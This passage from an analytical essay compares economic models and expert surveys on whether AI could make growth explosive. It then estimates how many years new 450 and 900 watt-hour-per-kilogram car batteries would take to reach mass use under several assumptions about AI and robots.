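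The lower elasticity would also explain a change in Jones's essay. According to Conversable Economist, the version published in summer 2026 estimates that AI could replace 50% of the economy's inputs and raise GDP by 19%. The formula gives 19% for a 50% share if σ is 0.2. So the newer work has faster growth in its most extreme case, but treats tasks as even harder to substitute for one another.

### When research speeds up other research

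*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) arrives at much faster growth by separating research into AI software, computer chips, and everything else. Progress in one helps the others. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaChip has reportedly helped design every generation of Google's AI chips since 2020, and those chips run better AI.

Spending on chips can create another feedback loop. When GDP rises, companies can buy more chips, and if AI on those chips can do research, the additional research raises output again. Human researchers don't create the same loop, because higher GDP doesn't lead people to have more children who become researchers.

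Diminishing returns work against these loops. Davidson and colleagues measure them with a number, β, for each kind of research. Every time the technology doubles in quality, the research effort needed to keep up the same pace rises by a factor of 2^β. For software they use a β of about 1, so the effort has to double. For the economy as a whole, β is 3.1 and the effort has to rise almost ninefold. For chips it is only 0.2, or 15% more effort for each doubling. (That fits the finding of Bloom and colleagues that chips now need 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, since about 21 doublings at 15% each multiply to roughly 18.)

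In the January version, Davidson and colleagues derive a simple condition for explosive growth:

f(goods) + f(software)/β(software) + f(chips)/β(chips) + f(other)/(α × β(other)) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI can do in that part of the economy, and α is labour's share of output, about 60%. The table shows the results for two cases.

| Part of the economy | What a fully automated sector adds to the total | AI does 13.3% of tasks everywhere | AI does all software research and 5% of everything else |
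|---|---|---|---|
| Producing goods and services | 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 5 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | **1.33** |

An economy in which AI did just over 13% of the tasks in every sector would therefore be at the threshold. Even 8% would be enough to double the long-run growth rate, according to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. The last column has the same mix of automation as their best-known simulation, in which output becomes infinite within six years. They describe that simulation as a back-of-the-envelope calculation that leaves out bottlenecks.

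The total is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. If β for software were 1.5 instead of 1, the last column would add up to 0.99, just too little for an explosion. Davidson and colleagues say this β has been difficult to estimate. Chan and colleagues give a range for r of 1.2 to 1.9, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 and would make an explosion more likely. The 13% threshold also depends on chips continuing to improve as easily as before. If chips became as hard to improve as software, the threshold would rise to 28%.

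Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee a quick explosion either. Close to it, Davidson and colleagues note, the process could take many decades.

### What separates the two results

Despite their different headlines, both papers contain a loop in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce automation, and in both, growth can explode if machines eventually do everything. They differ in how much unautomated tasks matter, where the loop starts, and how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks.

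Davidson and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution at 1, as in the last column of the design example, so explosive progress in some tasks is enough to speed up growth in the whole economy. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Jones and Tonetti have the better evidence. They cite Alwyn Young's 2025 estimate that the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.4 to 0.5. This is well below 1, though it isn't quite the same as the elasticity between tasks. The history of computers also suggests that abundance in one task doesn't make up for scarcity in others.

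The starting point favours Davidson and colleagues. Jones and Tonetti's feedback loop runs through the whole economy, which starts out growing at a few per cent a year, so even strong feedback takes decades to build up. AI is growing far faster. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the stock of AI computing power has doubled roughly every seven months since 2022. The computing needed to train a model to a given standard has also fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. A feedback loop that starts within AI could therefore become very powerful long before it showed up in GDP.

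In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for having a single stock of ideas, which means it can't represent AI that improves AI. Coey also objects that new ideas in the model improve every task in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks because removing those would be most profitable. Battery research supports this second objection, since researchers have responded to slow battery life tests by using AI to shorten them.

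Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, whose numbers grow with investment. This would change less than it seems to, because the model already has machines that companies can buy more of, and a digital worker is mathematically another such machine. Digital workers would speed up growth only by doing tasks that existing machines can't.

The largest disagreement is about how quickly AI will take over those tasks. In the data Jones and Tonetti use to simulate a continuation of the past, machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The computer-industry simulation starts at 4%. If people did 19% of tasks in 2023, a steady rate would have these effects:

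| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Time to halve the remainder | Time to go from 19% of tasks to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 41 years | 173 years |
| 4% | 17 years | 74 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 29 years |
| 30% | 2 years | 10 years |

The rate starts at only 4% in the simulations but rises over time, which is why the explosion can come around 2060. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In either model, growth would therefore be very fast if AI and robots came to do nearly everything within ten or fifteen years.

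Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general-purpose labour around the end of this decade, and the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. Bayesian Investor adds that the elasticity between human tasks stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks are things like energy instead of human labour. A similar removal of the labour bottleneck is how Binder's factories could double their output every year or so.

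But the argument assumes that AI will progress as quickly at physical tasks as it has at computer-based ones. Jones and Tonetti's examples of slow tasks include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. An AI system can practise coding millions of times a day, but it can't rewire millions of old buildings, each of which is different.

A middle case is also possible, in which growth explodes even though a long tail of tasks remains that only people can do. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines learn tasks from data. In the model, automation is always slow in the long run because people's share of tasks shrinks ever more gradually. But once companies can keep adding capital, growth still explodes, while wages stagnate.

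Other critics doubt that AI research would accelerate as easily as simple models imply. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that in a standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems implausible, so running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher may achieve little until its abilities improve. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when research is very fast, the time needed to develop each new AI system limits the acceleration, which can later end as research gets harder. But in its model, companies that share improvements can set off an acceleration together even if none of them could alone.

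### What economists and AI experts expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed five groups between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026 about what AI would do to the American economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, the respondents were 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public.

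The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, modestly higher than the 2% or so that government agencies and private forecasters usually expect over the next few years.

The survey also described a scenario of rapid AI progress. By 2030, AI would invent important technologies on its own and run companies as well as a very capable chief executive, while robots did nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast under it was growth of 3.5% a year in 2050, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues put the forecast for experts in general at around 4%, which suggests that the AI experts expected more growth than the economists.

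| Forecast or simulation | Annual growth | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, median in every group | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Survey, economists, rapid AI progress (2050) | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, economy like the computer industry (2040, per person) | Almost 10% | 7 years |
| Jones, newer version of the same simulation (per person) | 13% | 6 years |
| Bayesian Investor (2040) | At least 30% | Under 3 years |
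| Davidson and colleagues, six-year simulation | No limit | – |

The economists' 3.5% forecast is hard to reconcile with the scenario they were given. If robots did nearly every industrial task faster than people in 2030, most of the human weak links would be gone, and growth would be much faster even in Jones and Tonetti's model. In their written reasons, economists pointed out that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, and they mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. These are good reasons to expect a slow start in 2030, but they are less convincing for 2050, because robots could have built power stations and chip factories in the twenty years between.

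Some economists also noted that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth. That record is useful for predicting growth in economies that depend on human workers, but it is weak evidence about how fast an economy could grow if it could manufacture its workers.

The survey closed before AI's results in mathematics in autumn 2026, so experts would probably now put the chance of rapid progress above 14%. Their growth forecasts might not change much, though, because Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and much less about how soon it would arrive. For example, if average growth were 3.5% under rapid progress and 2.3% otherwise, raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would increase the overall forecast only from about 2.5% to 2.9%.

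Some economists have become more worried since then. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for urgent work on the economics of transformative AI. Davidson and all three co-authors were among the first to sign. The statement doesn't forecast a growth rate, so it shows concern that growth could speed up more than agreement that it will.

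Ege Erdil's November 2026 forecast, which is also more recent than the survey, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. If that date is right, the survey's forecast of 2.5% could be accurate for 2030 and far too low for 2050. If Patel's earlier date for expert-level AI is right, the survey's forecast could become too low years sooner.

### What the latest figures can show

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to a revised government estimate reported in Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Business investment in AI and consumer spending both contributed to the upward revision. This growth is fast, but a single quarter can be unusual. The figure also doesn't show whether AI is making anyone more productive, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody later finds a good use for it.

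Output per hour worked is a better measure, and so far its growth looks ordinary. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour outside farming had risen 2.1% from a year earlier. That growth rate is near the bottom of its range over the past two years and about the average since the Second World War, though higher than in the 2010s.

That number could include an effect of AI that statisticians can't yet detect. EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* argues that earlier technologies with many uses, such as electricity and the computer, brought periods of faster productivity growth. But the information technology boom of the late 1990s added only about 0.6 percentage points a year to one common measure of productivity, according to a study that the Forecasting Research Institute cites. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to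 the next, so statisticians would need several years of data to detect a similar boom with confidence.

Individual companies may provide earlier evidence. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, find that investing in AI raises companies' productivity, and trace the gain to knowledge that each company builds up by using AI. This knowledge takes time to accumulate and doesn't transfer easily to other companies, which would delay the effect on national figures. Imas argues in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains in small studies may not show up nationally because individual jobs have weak links too.

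In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, income per person was already growing by more than 4% a year in 2020. National figures show that the real economy hasn't grown that fast, so if it is going to behave like the computer industry, it started later than in the simulation. If the same forty-year path began in 2026, the explosion would come in the mid-2060s.

Productivity growth of 2.1% doesn't show which of the slower starts we are in, because it is compatible with both. If the past pattern continues, growth rises by only about half a percentage point in fifty years. In Davidson and colleagues' model, the effects may be small at first and then build up quickly.

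Workers' share of income might eventually give a clearer signal. In Jones and Tonetti's model, this share falls towards zero if machines can do every task, but stays roughly stable if the last tasks disappear only gradually. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits were 49.6% of American national income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the share had been falling slowly for decades before generative AI, so a slightly lower figure doesn't show that AI is the cause.

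Some of the most valuable results could also be missing from GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that AI might help people live several more decades in good health, which would matter far more to most of them than an extra percentage point of economic growth. A cheap medicine that prevented a disease could lower measured GDP at first, because hospitals would have fewer patients.

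## How many years from discovery to mass use, under different assumptions about AI?

A growth forecast for the whole economy can't show when one particular battery will arrive. In July 2026 Epoch AI published a proposal for estimating this one technology at a time, in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. State what the AI can do, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and which machines they control.
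3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

JS Denain and Anson Ho wrote the proposal, which gives their own views rather than those of Epoch AI as a whole. They could think of only one public example, Binder's analysis of solar power in an economy with plenty of robots.

The method adds assumptions about AI to exploratory engineering. Exploratory engineers design something to learn what future factories could make (Vladimir_Nesov, 2010, *Exploratory Engineering*), whereas ordinary engineers design something in order to make it.

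Long-range technology forecasts sometimes work, and Denain and Ho give two examples. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites could relay signals around the world about 19 years before it happened. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successes, and that the record might look much worse if anyone could count the failures. Both predictions also showed only that something was possible, which is easier than predicting when it will happen. For batteries, though, companies have been through most of the stages often enough to know roughly how long they take.

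Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligent AI would do. Denain and Ho reply that if a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. But if expert-level AI needed ten years, smarter AI might need only five. The estimates below are for AI about as good as the best human experts, so they could be too long for smarter AI, at least in the stages that depend on thinking.

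### Defining the two batteries

Both batteries are for cars. They must last at least 750 cycles and fifteen years, and cost about as much per kilowatt-hour as ordinary cells once factories make them in bulk. Mass use means widespread commercialisation, or the point when the number of cars with the battery reaches 20% of the eventual total.

The first cell stores 450 watt-hours per kilogram and can be made on existing production equipment. To reach that figure with a lithium-metal anode and today's cathodes, the electrodes would have to make up about five eighths of the cell's weight, which is difficult but possible. Nigel (2026) compared 541 cells in *Cell Energy Density Roadmap to 2035* and found that the best car-format cell in production holds 381 watt-hours per kilogram. Every car-sized cell that stores 450 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram is still a pre-production sample.

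The second battery stores 900 watt-hours per kilogram, more than today's cathodes allow even in theory. It needs a new chemistry and new factories. Lithium–sulphur is one candidate, since ChinaEVHome's *CATL Eyes Lithium-Air Batteries With Energy Density of 3,500 Wh/kg* (2026) gives an estimate of 800–1,000 watt-hours per kilogram for it.

The four assumptions about AI are no AI help, today's AI tools, abundant AI researchers who rely on human technicians, and AI that also runs robots. In the last two cases, the years are counted from when that kind of AI is already widespread, so they don't include the wait for it or for the first large wave of robots.

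### The 450 watt-hour cell

Because stages overlap, each row gives only the years a stage adds after the one before it. Figures marked J are judgements, so the totals are partly judgements too.

| Stage (years) | No AI help | Today's AI tools | Abundant AI researchers | AI with robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4–6 J | 2–4 J | 1–2 J | 0.5–1.5 J |
| Prototype and testing | 1–3 | 1–2 J | 0.5–1.5 J | 0.5–1 J |
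| Pilot line and qualification | 2–4 | 2–4 J | 1.5–3 J | 1–2 J |
| First factory | 0.5–1 J | 0.5–1 J | 0.5–1 J | 0–0.5 J |
| Growth to widespread commercialisation | 6–9 J | 6–9 J | 5–8 J | 4–6 J |
| **Discovery to first sale** | **3.5–8** | **3.5–7** | **2.5–5.5** | **1.5–3.5** |
| **Discovery to mass use** | **9.5–17** | **9.5–16** | **7.5–13.5** | **5.5–9.5** |
| **Start of search to mass use** | **13.5–23** | **11.5–20** | **8.5–15.5** | **6–11** |

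The two unmarked ranges come from Capgemini's *Accelerating Battery Cell Development* (2024), which gives 1–3 years before the first carmaker samples and 6–12 months for each of four rounds of samples. A typical test plan in *In Compliance Magazine* fits these ranges, with nearly three and a half years from the start of concept validation to the start of cell production.

Today's AI tools save the most time in discovery, because chemists need to test far fewer recipes. They also shorten the testing of early designs by predicting cycle life, but a carmaker still runs its own qualification tests. Large numbers of AI systems doing research could plan those tests better and overlap them. The Volta Foundation's *Defining Materials Qualification Pathways in the Battery Industry* (2026) recommends that customers start evaluating a new material before it is fully mature. Robots could prepare samples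 day and night, but qualification would still take about a year, because the carmaker would want some evidence of how the cells age.

The factory stage is short because a manufacturer can convert lines it already has. McKinsey's *Battery 2035* estimates that the industry had about 900 gigawatt-hours of excess capacity in 2025, enough for 15 million cars a year at 60 kilowatt-hours each.

Growth takes longest because owners replace only about a fifteenth of all cars each year. Suppose the new battery takes R years to go from none to all of new car sales, at a steady pace. Then:

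years to reach 20% of cars = √(6R) if R is 6 or more, or 3 + R/2 if R is less than 6

If R is 6, the answer is six years. If R is 14, the number of years Norway took to raise the electric share of new cars from about 3% to almost 98%, the answer is just over nine years. Neither answer changes if the battery ends up in only half of cars, because the 20% mark then halves as well.

Without AI, growth takes up about 40% of the time from the start of the search to mass use, based on the midpoint of each range. With robots, it takes up almost 60%. As AI improves, waiting for drivers to replace their cars makes up a larger share of the total time.

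### The 900 watt-hour cell

| Stage (years) | No AI help | Today's AI tools | Abundant AI researchers | AI with robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 10–30 J | 8–25 J | 3–10 J | 1.5–6 J |
| Prototype and testing | 1–3 | 1–3 J | 1–2.5 J | 1–1.5 J |
| Pilot line and qualification | 3–6 | 3–6 J | 2–4 J | 1.5–3 J |
| First factory | 2–4 J | 2–4 J | 1.5–3 J | 0.5–1.5 J |
| Growth to widespread commercialisation | 8–15 J | 8–15 J | 7–12 J | 4–8 J |
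| **Discovery to first sale** | **6–13** | **6–13** | **4.5–9.5** | **3–6** |
| **Discovery to mass use** | **14–28** | **14–28** | **11.5–21.5** | **7–14** |
| **Start of search to mass use** | **24–58** | **22–53** | **14.5–31.5** | **8.5–20** |

Discovery here means a laboratory cell that reaches the target energy and cycle life at the same time, without a large surplus of lithium or electrolyte. Its range is the least certain in the table because nobody knows how much work remains on lithium–sulphur and lithium–air. Today's tools help only a little because they have little data on these chemistries. Even for solid electrolytes, Cheng and colleagues list inconsistent data and poor reproducibility among the obstacles. The three-year minimum for AI researchers allows for four eight-month tests in a row. The 18-month minimum with robots allows for two, because robots could make enough cells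 to test many combinations at once.

The unmarked ranges are SES AI's estimates for new breakthroughs. They allow one to two years for each of three rounds of carmaker samples. QuantumScape shipped its first A-samples four years ago, and its cells are still at the sample stage.

For the factory, Dau, Kienzle and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to the Industrialization of Lithium-Ion Batteries in the Automotive Industry*, give a total of about 58 months in Germany:

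| Phase | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Planning | 42 |
| Permits | 65 |
| Construction | 73 |
| Installation and ramp-up | 67 |

In two of the three German projects they examined, permits took more than twice as long as this, probably in part because of the pandemic. Their total also assumes an experienced manufacturer and a mature product, so the first factory for a new chemistry could easily take longer. But a company can plan the factory and apply for permits while carmakers test its samples, so the table adds only two to four years. The best companies start production just 18 to 24 months after construction begins, according to McKinsey's *Gigafactory delivery on time*. Robots might build even faster, as Tesla's 168-day car factory suggests, but someone would first have to design machines for the new process.

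The no-AI column fits the history of lithium-ion reasonably well, at 12 years to market introduction and 27 to widespread commercialisation. The column's timeline is shorter than the median of 32 years for the thirteen successful technologies, and it assumes the battery succeeds, which most don't.

Discovery is the longest stage for this battery with no AI or with today's tools, taking almost half of the total time at the middle of the ranges. With abundant AI researchers, its share falls to just over a quarter, and growth becomes the longest stage.

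### Which input matters most?

The next table starts from the middle of the ranges for abundant AI researchers, then halves or doubles one input at a time. It relies on another judgement, that waiting for test results takes up half the time in the prototype and qualification stages. "Approval" means the whole qualification stage, and "demand" means the time the battery takes to reach all new car sales.

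| Input changed | 450 Wh/kg, halved | 450 Wh/kg, doubled | 900 Wh/kg, halved | 900 Wh/kg, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (years from discovery to mass use) | 10.5 | 10.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Test time | 9.7 | 12.1 | 15.3 | 18.9 |
| Approval | 9.4 | 12.8 | 15.0 | 19.5 |
| Factory construction | 10.1 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| Demand | 8.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 |

Demand has the largest effect on the time to mass use for both batteries, followed by approval. Factory construction matters much more for the 900 watt-hour cell than for the 450 watt-hour cell. If we measure only the time to first sale, demand has no effect and approval matters most, accounting for more than half of the four years the 450 watt-hour cell needs.

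Switching the market from cars to phones has a bigger effect than halving any of these inputs. A new battery would spread faster in phones because people replace them about every four years. If phone makers took two years to switch completely, the battery would be in 20% of phones after about 21 months. Using that figure instead of the growth stage for cars cuts the total for the 450 watt-hour cell from 10.5 years to less than six, and for the 900 watt-hour cell from 16.5 to less than nine. Qualification would probably be shorter too, because phones don't need a battery that lasts fifteen years.

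### What a two-year timetable would require

For the 450 watt-hour cell, two years from discovery to the first car sale is just about possible. The company would have to make full-size cells on an existing line within about three months. It would then run one six-month life test of 750 six-hour cycles, and the result would have to be good enough to avoid a redesign. The carmaker would have to finish all its sample rounds in about a year and accept a forecast of fifteen years' ageing based on that year's data. This would leave three months to start production.

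The 900 watt-hour cell would need all this and a new factory. Even at the speed of the best companies today, construction would have to begin within six months of the discovery, before the first life test had finished. An investor would risk at least a billion dollars on a cell that might fail.

A small first sale is much easier to achieve than mass use. A pilot line the size of Cuberg's could make enough cells for 550 small drones a month. A headline that a new battery is on sale within two years could therefore be true, but drivers could learn little from it about when they will get one.

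It is hard to see a new battery going from discovery to mass use in cars within two years without robots already doing most of the world's physical work, and governments or companies paying drivers to switch. Worldwide, 20% of cars is about 240 million. If the first sale came a year after discovery, manufacturers would have to put the battery into all of them during the second year. They would need 14.4 terawatt-hours of cells, nine times what the world used in 2025. Even if battery output doubled every year, as Binder calculates for a fully automated economy, it would take more than three years to grow that much. About 80 million cars are sold each year, so most of the cells would have to go into extra new cars or refitted old ones.

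Reaching the 20% mark in phones takes only about 14.4 gigawatt-hours, a thousandth as much. Mass use within two years of the first sale is realistic there, but mass use within two years of the discovery would require the battery to go on sale almost immediately.

### If the discovery already exists

Most of the discovery stage for the 450 watt-hour cell may already be over. The American company Amprius reached 450 watt-hours per kilogram years ago using a specialised process. In 2025 it announced a cell with the same energy density that can be made with existing manufacturing equipment, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Amprius unveils high performance lithium ion battery for demanding aviation applications* (2025). Electronics For You reports that a 500 watt-hour version for uncrewed aircraft should go on sale by the end of 2026.

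Other companies are close. EVMagz reports that a lithium-metal prototype from Sion Power lasted more than 800 cycles at 400 watt-hours per kilogram in independent tests, and that the company aims to be ready for volume production by 2028. S&P Global's *Ganfeng Lithium advances high-energy solid-state lithium-metal batteries toward small-batch production* reports that the Chinese company has begun making small batches of a cell in the 500 watt-hours per kilogram class, though it holds only 10 ampere-hours.

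A car version still has to combine that energy with a long life, fast charging and a low price. QuantumScape's latest design shows how hard this is. Its cells lasted 1,000 cycles without the heavy clamping that many solid-state cells need, according to Joule Post's *QuantumScape Osprey Solid-State Battery Reaches 1,000 Cycles at 1 Atmosphere* (2026). But their five-minute charge was at 80 °C, and their energy density of 1,100 watt-hours per litre is a projection.

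If one of these cells is good enough to enter qualification now, then with today's AI tools it would go on sale in a car in two and a half to five years, between 2029 and 2031, based on the first table. Mass use would follow between about 2035 and 2040. This roughly agrees with Nigel, who projects 440–560 watt-hours per kilogram for the best car-format production cell in 2035. Having abundant AI researchers today would bring mass use forward by less than two years.

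An existing discovery would matter much more for the 900 watt-hour cell. At the middle of the ranges, going from today's tools to abundant AI researchers saves about 14 years, counting from the start of the search, and ten of those years come from faster discovery. If somebody had already made the discovery, AI researchers would save only four or five years.

It is debatable whether anyone has made a lithium–air battery with four times the energy density of lithium-ion. A team led by Mohammad Asadi built a lithium–air cell that lasted slightly more than 1,000 cycles, when no comparable cell had got past 200, according to Aerospace America. ChinaEVHome credits an American team with 1,200 watt-hours per kilogram over 1,000 cycles in the laboratory. The US Department of Energy's *Innovative Lithium-Air Battery Design Poised to Increase Energy Storage* (2025) describes a similar gain, four times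 the energy density of lithium-ion, only as potential. A laboratory cell also leaves out much of the weight of a finished battery, including the equipment that cleans the incoming air. Industry observers expect large-scale commercialisation to take at least another decade, which is plausible only if the remaining problems are mostly engineering.
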